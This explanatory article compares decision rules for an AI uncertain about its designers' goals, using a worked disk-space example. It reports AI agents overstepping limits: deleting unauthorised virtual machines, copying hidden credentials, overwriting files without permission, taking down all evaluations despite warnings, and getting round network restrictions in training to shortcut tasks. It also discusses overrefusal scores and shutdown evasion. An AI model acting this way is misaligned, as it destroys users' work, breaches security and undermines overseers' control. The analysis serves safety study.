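# Choosing a policy when an AI cannot tell which of several goals its designers intended: averaging, minimax regret and robust satisficing

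## Several goals that fit the same instructions

An AI system learns what its designers want from limited evidence, such as a written instruction, examples of someone doing the task, or a scoring rule the designers wrote for its training. That evidence usually fits more than one goal. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for this situation. The system can pursue the likeliest goal, aim for the best average result across all the candidates, guard against the worst case, minimise its largest regret, or look for an action that is acceptable under as many goals as possible. These rules often lead to the same action, and the choice between them matters most when misreading the goal would have serious consequences.

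OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety report published with the model, describes a small example. A user inside the company had authorised the model, working as a coding agent, to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent looked for the names in one section of the company's systems and did not find them. Without asking, it picked three other machines, killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed folders of code. It later acknowledged that this may have destroyed work on one machine that had not yet been saved to a project's version history. It stopped after the user objected.

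OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions "too permissively", as if the agent may do anything the user has not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. To test whether this behaviour was becoming more common, the company had GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, each continue the openings of real internal coding sessions in a simulated environment, and graded the results with an automated monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, although the rate was still low.

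The user in the deletion case may have needed those three machines deleted and everything else kept, or may have wanted to free some computing capacity and listed three machines that looked idle. If the agent had found the names where it first looked, both goals would have led to the same deletions, and nobody would have learned which was right. But the names were missing, and the instruction did not cover that situation. A user who wanted only those machines gone would want the agent to stop, while one who wanted capacity might have accepted substitutes.

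OpenAI does not report that the agent weighed these readings against each other, and some overreach has little to do with ambiguity. Anthropic gives an example in the 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model took down all similar evaluations for all users. Anthropic calls this reckless, its shorthand for cases where a model appears to ignore common-sense or stated limits on its actions. When its researchers examined the model's internal activity during various kinds of unwanted behaviour, they regularly found active representations of rule violation. A better rule for choosing among possible goals would probably have helped little in this case, because the researcher's warnings had already ruled out the broad reading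 of the request.

### Rewards, policies and what the evidence leaves open

The standard vocabulary for these problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical score. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does or brings about, with higher numbers being better. A courier's reward function might add one point for each parcel delivered and subtract two for each one broken. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. The courier's policy might be to ring the bell, wait a minute, and leave the parcel on the porch if nobody comes.

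A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of the whole task. It has four parts: the possible states (where the van is, which parcels remain), the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state, and the reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, usually with a discount so that later rewards count for somewhat less. If all four parts are known, the best policy can be computed, though this sometimes takes a great deal of computation. Here the agent has only evidence about the reward function.

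A reward hypothesis is one candidate for the reward function that the designers intended. Suppose the courier's manager has said only "deliver everything by noon". The manager may count a parcel as delivered when the customer has it in hand, or as soon as it lies at the right address. The posterior is the set of probabilities that the courier gives to these hypotheses after seeing what the manager said or did. Bayes' rule supplies it:

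P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The updated probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed behaviour if that hypothesis were true, rescaled so that the updated probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the courier starts at 50% for each hypothesis and watches the manager make twenty deliveries. Every customer is at home, and the manager hands over every parcel. That behaviour is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probabilities stay at 50%, and two hundred more such deliveries wouldn't change them. Then one customer is out, and the manager leaves the parcel on the porch. If a manager who cared about hand delivery would do that 10% of the time, and one who cared only about the address would do it 80% of the time, the probability of the "right address" hypothesis rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about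 89%. The probabilities change only when the courier observes a case where the hypotheses predict different behaviour. The courier still hasn't seen what the manager would do in the rain, or at a block of flats with a shared hallway.

All the usual kinds of evidence have this gap. Instructions are short, and people who write them mention the exceptions that occur to them. In another of OpenAI's cases, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. The job could not read its files, so the agent searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied some of them to another machine and restarted the job. The instruction fits both a wish to keep the job running by any means and a wish to keep it running with the access already granted. Anthropic reports a similar case in its later system card for Claude Mythos 5. Asked to publish one document, the model argued in its reasoning that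 the request also covered, "less explicitly", overwriting a separate source file. It had no permission to do that.

Demonstrations cover only the situations that came up while someone was demonstrating, so several goals can fit them. Some ambiguity would remain even if they covered every situation. In an early mathematical treatment of learning rewards from behaviour, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Part of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change which policy is best. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when reward functions favour the same behaviour in every case so far but different behaviour in the next one.

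Even a numerical reward can fit several goals, because designers choose the numbers with particular situations in mind. In Lavaland, a small simulated task, the designer scores a robot's routes over grass and dirt without having considered lava. A real case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which occasionally got round network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut the assigned task. Anthropic found attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes and successes in about 0.01%. A score for correct answers fits both the goal "solve the problem" and the goal "obtain the answer". Researchers call the unintended goal a proxy goal when it rewards the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. An agent faces uncertainty about the goal only if it treats the written reward as evidence of what its designers wanted, rather than taking it literally.

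### Deep uncertainty and the rival rules

The rules differ mainly in how much they rely on the posterior. An insurer with decades of fire records faces known risk. Nobody can tell which house will burn, but the insurer and its critics can agree on roughly how many will. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of risk from uncertainty that cannot be measured. Deep uncertainty is a more recent term for situations in which people cannot agree on, or justify, probabilities for the possibilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, working with the American research institute RAND, defined it broadly in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* to include disagreement about how the world works, how likely its possible states are, and how to value the outcomes.

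That last clause applies fairly well to an AI that is unsure of its designers' goal. The courier's "one time in ten" was invented. A real system would need a model of how people with a given wish tend to speak and act, and starting probabilities for the wishes themselves, but there are no agreed figures for either. The intended goal may also be missing from the list, in which case all of the posterior probability falls on wrong answers.

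Uncertainty about goals is not always deep, though. A company with ten thousand logged deletion requests could count how often users accepted a substitute for a missing machine, then use that frequency to estimate probabilities much as an insurer does. Many practical cases probably fall between deep uncertainty and well-estimated probabilities.

The main rules, with their origins, are these:

- The most-likely rule picks the likeliest reward hypothesis and maximises it alone, much as a statistician might report a single best estimate.
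- Averaging maximises expected value over all the reward hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. It grew out of the mathematics of gambling, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it a foundation in personal probabilities in 1954.
- Maximin chooses the policy whose worst value under any hypothesis is highest. It goes back to Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s analysed statistical decisions as a game against nature.
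- Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret under any hypothesis is smallest, regret being the value of the best available policy minus the value of the chosen one. Savage proposed it in 1951, in a paper on Wald's theory.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases, and a cautious agent can choose the policy that makes this average as good as possible. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev introduced the name in 2000, in work on investment portfolios.
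- Robust satisficing chooses the policy that stays good enough under the widest range of hypotheses or errors. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word from the 1950s for settling on an option that meets a threshold instead of searching for the best one.
- Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, measures how far the truth can depart from a best estimate before a policy falls below the threshold.
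- Robust decision making (RDM), the method of Lempert, Popper and Bankes, tests plans against many simulated futures and revises them where they fail.

The most-likely rule, averaging and CVaR all need probabilities. Maximin and minimax regret need only a list of hypotheses and a value for each policy under each of them. Info-gap theory starts from one best estimate, which may be poor, and measures how wrong that estimate can be before a policy's result becomes unacceptable.

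Most of this work concerned uncertainty about the world. Wald considered uncertainty about the true state of nature, and the RAND group considered uncertainty about the course of the coming century. Applying the rules to goals means replacing states of the world with reward hypotheses. This mostly works, except that two reward hypotheses have no common unit until somebody supplies one, whereas a planner of flood defences can express the damage in every future in money.

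An agent can often ask the user, too. In a Markov decision process, asking a question is an action like any other, and its drawbacks are the delay and the demand on the user's attention. "Stop and ask" is therefore an option alongside "delete" and "substitute" under every rule on the list. In the case of the missing machines, a question would have taken perhaps a minute of the user's time.

### What counts as safer

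One policy is safer than another if it better avoids results that are very bad under the goal the designers intended, regardless of what the agent believes that goal to be. An agent can score highly under the reward hypothesis it settled on and still have wiped the wrong machine. A comparison of policies must also count lost performance, since an agent that refuses every request never deletes anything by mistake but is useless.

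AI developers already measure both overreach and needless caution. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had AI investigators probe the model in about 2,900 simulated sessions, and another model scored the transcripts on several dozen scales. One scale, "reckless tool-use", covers consequential actions that go beyond what the user asked for and could have effects that are hard to reverse. Another, "overrefusal", covers turning down requests that are unlikely, on balance, to cause harm. Mythos 5 did clearly better than Claude Mythos Preview on overrefusal and slightly worse on reckless tool-use. The two models differ in too many ways to conclude that less refusing caused more recklessness, but either scale alone would give the wrong idea of the change. OpenAI also treats needless caution as a fault, and built a test environment focused on agents that ask for confirmation when the task is clear and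 no policy requires it.

How much performance is worth giving up for a given amount of safety depends on the task, and above all on whether the user can undo the damage. An unnecessary question wastes a little time, while deleted work may take days to redo or be lost for good. A fair comparison of two rules needs both average and worst-case scores, because an average can hide a rare disaster among many good results, and a worst-case score leaves out the performance lost to caution on ordinary days.

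Scoring a policy against the intended goal requires someone who knows that goal. In a simulated task, the experimenters write the intended reward and can score every policy against it exactly. In real use, they have to infer the goal from signs such as a user's objection, or from a monitor's judgement of what a reasonable user would have objected to, which is itself a guess about what someone wanted.

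## One decision worked out under each rule

A company tells an AI agent to free disk space on a shared server. The agent can see how old each file is and when someone last opened it, but the instruction leaves open how much it may destroy along the way. Three reward hypotheses fit the instruction:

- H1: free as much space as possible (probability 0.5).
- H2: free space, but break no live project (probability 0.3).
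- H3: keep all audit records, the files that an inspector may later ask to see (probability 0.2).

The agent has five policies to choose from, each with a value under each hypothesis:

| Policy | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete all old files | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| B: delete old files, but spare recently opened ones | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| C: archive most old files, delete some | 75 | 65 | 15 |
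| D: compress old files, delete nothing | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| E: delete temporary files only | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The H1 column is the percentage of the reclaimable space that a policy frees. H2 starts from the same number and subtracts a penalty for projects that stop working. A loses 80 points because it breaks live projects that still read old files, while D and E break nothing and lose no points. Under H3 the space doesn't matter. Hardly anyone opens audit records, so B deletes them, as A does. D keeps every record, but an inspector would have to unpack each one and check that it is intact. E leaves the records untouched.

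All these numbers are fictional. They show how the rules differ, not which rule is right.

No policy in the table beats another under all three hypotheses. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness Metrics* that if one did, the choice of rule would not affect how those two ranked. Their paper compares decision rules for problems such as water supply and flood protection, and breaks each rule into three steps. The first step leaves the values as they are or converts them into regrets or into passes and fails. The second selects all the hypotheses or only some of them, such as the worst. The third combines the remaining values into one score for each policy. Two rules can disagree because they differ at any of these steps.

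### Rules that use the values directly

In the formulas below, pᵢ stands for the probability of hypothesis i, and Vᵢ(x) for the value of policy x under it.

The most-likely rule finds the hypothesis k with the largest probability and ignores the rest:

choose the x that maximises Vₖ(x)

Here k is H1, and A has the highest value under H1, so the agent deletes all old files. The 20 and the 0 in A's row don't affect the choice, and neither does the size of H1's lead in probability. The agent would still choose A if the probabilities were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

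Averaging weights every value by its probability:

choose the x that maximises p₁V₁(x) + p₂V₂(x) + p₃V₃(x)

B's probability-weighted average is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 63. C scores 60, A 56, D 46 and E 16, so the agent chooses B. It accepts a one-in-five chance of the worst result under H3 because B does well under the other two hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent that averages over reward functions behaves like one that is certain of their mean. An agent certain that A was worth 56, B 63 and C 60 would also choose B, so disagreement among the three hypotheses about B affects the choice only through B's average.

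Maximin looks only at each policy's lowest value:

choose the x that maximises the smallest of V₁(x), V₂(x), V₃(x)

The lowest values are 0 for A and B, 15 for C, 30 for D and 10 for E. The agent therefore chooses D, compressing the files and deleting nothing. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the agent would choose D even if H3 had a probability of one in a million.

An agent can apply maximin to a policy with many steps in two ways, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for each. The agent can add up the value of the whole plan under each hypothesis and take the lowest total, or it can take the lowest value at each step and add those up. Suppose a two-step plan earns 60 and then 0 under one hypothesis, and 0 and then 60 under another. The plan scores 60 by the first method and 0 by the second, because the worst case at each step comes from a different hypothesis. The second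 method is more cautious because it guards against a combination of goals that no single hypothesis describes.

CVaR lies between averaging and maximin. If f is the stated worst fraction of cases, its formula is:

CVaR(x) = the largest value, over all numbers c, of c − (1/f) × Σ pᵢ × max(c − Vᵢ(x), 0)

When f is 50%, the worst half of C's distribution consists of H3 (probability 0.2, value 15) and H2 (probability 0.3, value 65). Their weighted average is (0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 65) / 0.5 = 45. D scores 42 and B scores 36, so the agent chooses C. If f is 20% or less, each policy's CVaR equals its lowest value, and the agent chooses D, as it did under maximin. If f is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and it chooses B. D is best when f is below 40%, C when f is between 40% and 80%, and B when f is above 80%.

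### Regret

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available under the same hypothesis:

Regretᵢ(x) = (the largest Vᵢ of any policy) − Vᵢ(x)

choose the x that minimises the largest of Regret₁(x), Regret₂(x), Regret₃(x)

The best available values are 100 under H1 (from A), 65 under H2 (from C) and 40 under H3 (from E). Subtracting each row of the first table from these gives the regrets:

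| Policy | H1 | H2 | H3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| D | 50 | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| E | 90 | 55 | 0 | 90 |

C has the smallest maximum regret, at 25. Whichever of the possible goals the company intended, the agent could not have done more than 25 points better than C. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) shows that, in general, no policy outperforms the chosen one by more than the chosen policy's maximum regret, whichever feasible reward function is the true one.

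Maximin's choice, D, has the second-largest maximum regret in the table. Every policy has a low value under H3, so maximin's choice depends mainly on the values there, and D scores 30. Regret is instead measured from the best policy's value, which is only 40 under H3. D falls 10 points short of that and C 25, but under H1 D falls 50 points short of the best policy, twice as many as C. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret partly because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that function. But the best value depends on which policies are listed, so adding one can change the choice between the existing ones.

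### Good enough under as many hypotheses as possible

The counting rule needs a threshold t, the level of value that counts as good enough:

choose the x with the largest share of hypotheses for which Vᵢ(x) ≥ t

When the threshold t is 30, D passes under all three hypotheses, B and C under two each, and A and E under one each. When t is 65, C passes under H1 and H2, A and B pass only under H1, and D and E pass under none. The agent therefore chooses D at the lower threshold, compressing everything, and C at the higher one, archiving most files and deleting some. Weighting the hypotheses by probability instead of equally would not change either choice.

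McPhail and colleagues call the rule Starr's domain criterion, after the author who proposed it in 1963. They could not place it at one point on their scale from bold to cautious, because its caution depends on the threshold. They say a very demanding threshold makes the rule highly risk-averse, but in the disk-space case any threshold above 90 would lead the agent to A, the only policy that can still pass anywhere. The rule also produces ties, as at a threshold of 40, where B, C and D each pass twice. It ignores how badly each one fails under H3, where B scores 0 and D scores 30.

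Info-gap theory also starts from a threshold, but it measures how much error a policy can withstand. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, gives the general formula:

robustness(x, t) = the largest a for which R(x, u) ≥ t for every u in U(a)

Here u is the uncertain quantity, and R(x, u) is the result of policy x if u is the true value. U(a) is a set of possible values of u that contains only the best estimate when a is 0 and widens as a grows. An agent using the theory chooses the policy with the greatest robustness at the threshold the agent needs.

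For the disk-space agent, the values stay fixed and the probabilities are uncertain. Suppose the right probabilities are (1 − a) times the estimate plus a times any other distribution. If a is 0.1, nine tenths of the weight follows the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the estimate, and the remaining tenth could fall anywhere. In the worst case it all falls on the hypothesis under which the policy does worst. The average value that a policy can guarantee is then:

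(1 − a) × mean + a × minimum

Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for a gives the robustness:

robustness = (mean − threshold) / (mean − minimum)

The result cannot exceed 1, because an estimate cannot be more than entirely wrong, and it is 0 if the threshold lies above the mean. For C at a threshold of 45, it is (60 − 45) / (60 − 15), or one third. A third of the weight could be wrong in the worst possible way and C would still average 45. The robustness of the four serious candidates at three thresholds is as follows (E has none at any of them):

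| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 2% | 13% | 11% | 0% |
| 45 | 20% | 29% | 33% | 6% |
| 35 | 38% | 44% | 56% | 69% |

B is the most robust choice for thresholds above 52.5 and up to 63, where its robustness reaches zero. C is most robust from about 38.3 to 52.5, and D is most robust between 15 and about 38.3. At thresholds of 15 or lower, C and D tie because neither can fall below 15 under any probabilities.

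The ranking changes because a policy with a high average can also lose more as the possible error grows. B's guaranteed average falls in a straight line from 63 towards 0, while C's falls from 60 to 15 and D's from 46 to 30. B loses its lead over C when one sixth of the weight has moved, which raises the probability of H3 from 0.2 to one third and gives both policies an average of 52.5. A never leads because it starts below B and also ends at 0.

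Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, proves a general version of this for linear models. The robustness curves of two options cross if and only if the option with the better estimated result is also more sensitive to error. When they cross, someone who demands a high result should choose the option with the better estimate, and someone content with less should choose the option less sensitive to error, even though both people accept the same estimates.

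Ben-Haim illustrates this result with monetary policy. *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020) contains an example closer to the disk-space agent, with lotteries whose prizes are known but whose probabilities are uncertain. If a risky lottery looks only slightly better than a safe one and its probabilities are much less certain, the curves cross at low robustness, and anyone who wants more than a little protection from error takes the safe lottery. B and C follow this pattern, with means only three points apart. In the same notes, an agent that is unsure only about how much it values the prizes chooses as an expected-value maximiser would. The analyst's decision about what to treat as uncertain can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

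Info-gap robustness is easy to confuse with maximin because both involve a worst case. Suppose the company knows that at most 40% of the weight could be wrong. Within that limit, maximin compares the guaranteed averages of 37.8 for B, 42 for C and 39.6 for D, and chooses C. An info-gap agent that needs an average of 55 chooses B, because B meets that requirement over a slightly wider range of errors, and accepts that B could turn out worse than C. Ben-Haim makes the same comparison and leaves the choice to the decision-maker's priorities. He also notes that maximin requires knowing the largest possible error, while his method does not. McPhail and colleagues, however, give info-gap's dependence on a single estimate as a reason for leaving it out of their comparison.

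*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) works out how many animals to test, using info-gap theory, Bayesian expected cost (a form of averaging) and a third method for imprecise probabilities. The most robust number of tests again depends on the threshold, here the critical cost, which is the highest cost that the decision-maker will accept. At one setting of the Bayesian model, the first two methods agree closely.

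Unlike these rules, robust decision making has no single formula. An analyst using it here would see that B fails under H3 and revise the plan, most obviously by exempting the folder of audit records, which might take up very little space.

### What happens when the units change

The highest value in the H3 column is 40, while the highest under H1 is 100. Nothing in the request justifies this difference. Someone who cares only about audit records ranks E first, then D, then C, with A and B last. That ranking stays the same if every H3 value triples or if every H3 value rises by 100.

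Adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number generally leaves the best policy unchanged, so anyone comparing rewards from different models first has to set a scale, according to *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021). *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) adds that multiplying by a positive number preserves even the full ordering of policies. An agent that watched somebody choose the best policy for the audit records every time could not tell whether the H3 values were 0, 0, 15, 30 and 40 or three times as large.

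While an agent has one goal, this freedom is harmless. With several goals it can change the decision. The last column of this table uses another conversion, which divides each hypothesis's values by the highest value any policy reaches under it, so that the best result under every hypothesis is 1:

| Rule | Original values | H3 × 3 | H3 + 100 | Each divided by its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-likely rule | A | A | A | A |
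| Averaging | B | C | B | C |
| CVaR, worst half | C | C | B | C |
| Minimax regret | C | D | C | D |
| Maximin | D | D | C | D |

The most-likely rule's choice never changes because it uses only one hypothesis. Adding 100 to every value under H3 doesn't change averaging's choice either, because H3 has a probability of 0.2 and every policy's average rises by the same 20 points. Tripling the H3 values does change it, from B to C. C scores 15 under H3, so its average rises to 66, while B scores 0 there and stays at 63. For averaging, this tripling has the same effect as raising H3's weight from 0.2 to 0.6 while leaving the other weights at 0.5 and 0.3. Averaging chooses B while the multiplier is below 2, C from 2 to about 5.7, D from there to 16, and E above 16. Even a careful estimate of the probabilities therefore does little to determine the choice until someone also decides how to scale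 the values under each hypothesis.

Minimax regret is also sensitive to scale. Tripling the H3 values raises C's regret under H3 from 25 to 75 and D's from 10 to 30. D's largest regret is still 50, under H1, but that is now the smallest maximum in the table, so the rule picks D. Adding a constant has no effect, because it raises the best available value and the chosen policy's value equally, which leaves their difference unchanged.

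Maximin compares values across hypotheses directly, so either change can affect its choice. It still chooses D when the H3 values are tripled. Adding 100 raises every H3 value to at least 100, so the lowest values now come from H1 and H2. C's lowest value is then 65 and D's is 50, so maximin switches to C, and the agent archives and deletes files instead of deleting nothing. After adding 100, D is also never the most robust choice under info-gap, because C has both a higher mean and a higher minimum.

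These choices change only when the hypotheses are rescaled or shifted by different amounts. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that a worst-case policy stays the same if every reward function in the set is multiplied by the same positive number and has the same constant added. Separately learned goals have no common unit, so nothing rules out unequal changes.

Researchers set the missing zero by convention. Economists often give one chosen action a reward of zero in every state, and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this convention and another standard one, which sets the average reward over all actions to zero. The two conventions lead the disk-space agent to different policies under maximin. Taking E as the zero means subtracting E's values from every row. E then scores 0 under all three hypotheses and every other policy has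 a negative value under H3, so maximin chooses E and the agent deletes only temporary files. Setting the average of the five policies to zero under each hypothesis makes maximin choose C instead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized that their own worst-case planner depends on where zero is set. If values are shifted so that one action always scores zero, the planner picks that action unless another beats it under every hypothesis. No policy in the disk-space table beats another that consistently, so maximin could pick any of the five, depending on which is set to zero. In effect, whoever sets the zero chooses what the agent does when in doubt, which can be useful. If zero is the robot's starting position, for example, the robot tends to stay put when its estimates of the reward vary widely. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got their best results by setting zero to the average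 of what the robot would have encountered in training, though they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

Comparing the goals also requires a convention for scaling their scores. *MORAL* (2022), a method for combining several learned rewards, divides each reward by the total that its own expert policy earns, which resembles the last column of the table above. This treats full success as equally important under every goal, so perfectly preserved audit records count for as much as a completely cleared disk. The company might agree, or it might face a large fine for a missing record and find the comparison absurd.

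The counting rule has the same problem if it uses one threshold for all three hypotheses. With H3 raised by 100 and the threshold still at 30, B, C and D all pass under every hypothesis, and the rule no longer favours compression. One fix is to set a separate threshold for each hypothesis. Ben-Haim allows this when a decision has several reward functions, and then judges a policy by whichever requirement is most vulnerable to error. The company could require at least 50 under H1, 50 under H2 and 30 under H3. If H3's values triple, its threshold also triples, to 90, and D still passes all three tests. The company would have to decide what is acceptable under each goal, which is probably easier than deciding how many gigabytes an audit record is worth.

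## Theory: averaging over the possible goals

As the disk-space case showed, an agent that averages over its reward hypotheses acts as if it were certain of their mean, but only if it can learn nothing more about the goal before it acts. Researchers have responded by making the agent plan more cautiously and by letting it ask about the goal.

### Why averaging reduces to a single goal

Let d(s, a) be the average number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. The policy's value under hypothesis i, whose reward function is Rᵢ, is then a sum over all states and actions:

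Vᵢ = Σ d(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a)

Averaging multiplies each Vᵢ by the probability pᵢ and adds up the results. Because d is the same under every hypothesis, the terms can be regrouped:

average value = Σ d(s, a) × [p₁R₁(s, a) + p₂R₂(s, a) + …]

The bracketed term is the mean reward for taking action a in state s. The policy with the highest average value is therefore the best policy for the mean reward function, so an agent could discard the separate hypotheses and keep only that function.

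The regrouping fails if the agent can learn more about the goal along the way. A courier who can phone the manager will choose a route based on the answer. The visits then differ between hypotheses, so d can no longer be taken outside the bracket. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the equivalence as well known and notes that it assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward.

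Without that chance to learn, the amount of disagreement between hypotheses makes no difference. In Lavaland, the training maps contain no lava, so the designer's reward is consistent with lava being good, bad or neutral. Suppose half the probability falls on +10 for crossing a square of lava and half on −10. The mean is 0, so the robot treats lava like ground that every hypothesis rates at 0, and crosses it if that route is shorter. In their work on inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected averaging because it would have ignored the uncertainty they had computed.

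Averaging can still choose differently from the most-likely rule. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a file is junk and deleting it gains 1 point, and a 40% chance that it is a needed record and deleting it loses 10. The most-likely rule deletes the file, but deletion has a mean score of −3.4, so averaging keeps the file. Averaging can also choose a compromise that is not the best option under any of the hypotheses, as it did with B in the disk-space case.

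### The case for averaging

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if it gave each outcome a numerical score and maximised the average score. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z (transitivity). No outcome is so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs an ordinary gain (continuity). Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two it prefers (independence). In 1954 Savage proved a theorem that derives the probabilities from the agent's choices as well.

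Maximin violates the independence axiom. Suppose one policy is worth 10 under the first of two hypotheses and 0 under the second, and another policy has these values reversed. Maximin scores both policies at 0, but it ranks a coin toss between them higher, because the toss is worth 5 on average under either hypothesis. An agent that satisfied independence and valued the two policies equally would value the coin toss the same as either policy.

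These arguments persuade only people who accept the conditions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that Lara Buchak has challenged independence and Larry Temkin has challenged transitivity. Completeness is especially doubtful when an AI learns from people's choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider the usual way of training language models on human preferences, in which a person must pick one of two answers. A person who finds the two incomparable may choose differently on different days. An AI that assumes complete preferences will attribute this inconsistency to human error, even though the person had no preference to report.

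A more practical argument concerns losses an agent could have avoided whatever the goal was. Suppose the disk-space agent gets two requests in a week from a company that cares either about space or about records. The first is to delete some logs, which is worth 10 if the company cares about space and −6 if it cares about records. The second is to restore old records from a backup, which takes up space and is worth −6 if the company cares about space and 10 if it cares about records. An agent that applies maximin to each request separately refuses both, since either could lose 6, and ends the week with 0. Doing both jobs would have earned 4 under either goal.

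An averaging agent avoids this as long as it gives each goal some probability and uses the same probabilities both times. Its average score for the two requests together is the sum of its average scores for each, so making the best choice on each request also gives the best total on average. No other pair of choices can then have a better total under every goal. A maximin agent can also avoid this by planning both requests as one policy, but that is harder for a company that runs thousands of agents on separate requests.

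Averaging also uses all the evidence about which goal is more likely, while maximin ignores that evidence. One can therefore work out which probabilities would justify a cautious choice. In the disk-space case, maximin chose D, which compresses the files and deletes nothing. If the probabilities of H1 and H2 stay in a ratio of five to three, an averaging agent chooses D only when the probability of H3 is between about 59% and 80%. Anyone who prefers D when H3 has a probability of 20% needs some other reason for caution.

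Defenders of averaging reply that the values should already reflect this reason. If losing audit records would be a disaster, the reward hypothesis should assign the loss a large penalty. Suppose that under H3 losing all the records subtracts a further L points, and that C, which deletes some files, loses a quarter of the records. B then has the highest average when L is below 20, C when L is between 20 and 280, and D when L is above 280. With a large enough penalty, averaging leads to the same choice as maximin, but someone has to put a figure on the loss, which others can dispute.

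The reply works best for disasters that somebody has foreseen, unlike the lava in Lavaland. An averaging robot would still avoid lava if some hypotheses assigned it a large negative reward and none assigned it a positive one. For example, a 5% chance of −100 and a 95% chance of 0 give a mean of −5. The robot's caution depends on its prior probabilities, and a prior symmetric around zero would give it no reason to avoid lava.

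Benavoli and colleagues object that a finite penalty can always be outweighed. If an agent loses 1,000 points for evading a shutdown order, a task worth 1,001 makes evasion the better choice. They propose giving the order lexical priority, meaning the agent compares options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. This abandons the continuity condition. And if every action carries a slightly different chance of disobedience, ties never occur and the task never counts.

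*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) builds caution into the decision rule instead. The agent first discards policies whose risk exceeds stated limits, including a limit on CVaR, then picks the remaining policy with the highest average. If the company required an average of at least 40 over the worst half of cases, only C and D would pass, and the agent would choose C. Nobody has to put a number on how bad each disaster would be, but somebody still has to choose the limits.

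### Where the probabilities come from

The 20% for H3 doesn't have to be exact, because averaging chooses B as long as that probability is below one third. Errors in the estimate matter more when a small probability multiplies an enormous loss. Suppose an action gains 5 points for certain but might lose 100,000. If the chance of the loss is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 10 and the agent refuses. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 0.1 and the agent goes ahead. Few people could say which of these probabilities is closer to the truth for a goal that nobody has tested.

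Giving every hypothesis the same probability is not neutral, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the hypotheses. With H1, H2 and H3, each gets a third. If someone splits H3, which concerns audit records, into one hypothesis about tax records and one about safety records, each of the four hypotheses gets a quarter. The total probability for audit records then rises from a third to a half without any new evidence.

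Thorstad criticises a similar step in a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about which goals a trained agent is likely to acquire. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the best behaviour in training. Suppose one of these functions makes the agent shut down in a new situation. Swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training equally well. Under this second function, shutting down is a mistake if the agent discounts the future only slightly. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that training teaches general features. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, even though countless reward functions distinguish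 between the two. This objection is strong, and it applies just as well to an agent that assigns equal probabilities to its designers' possible goals.

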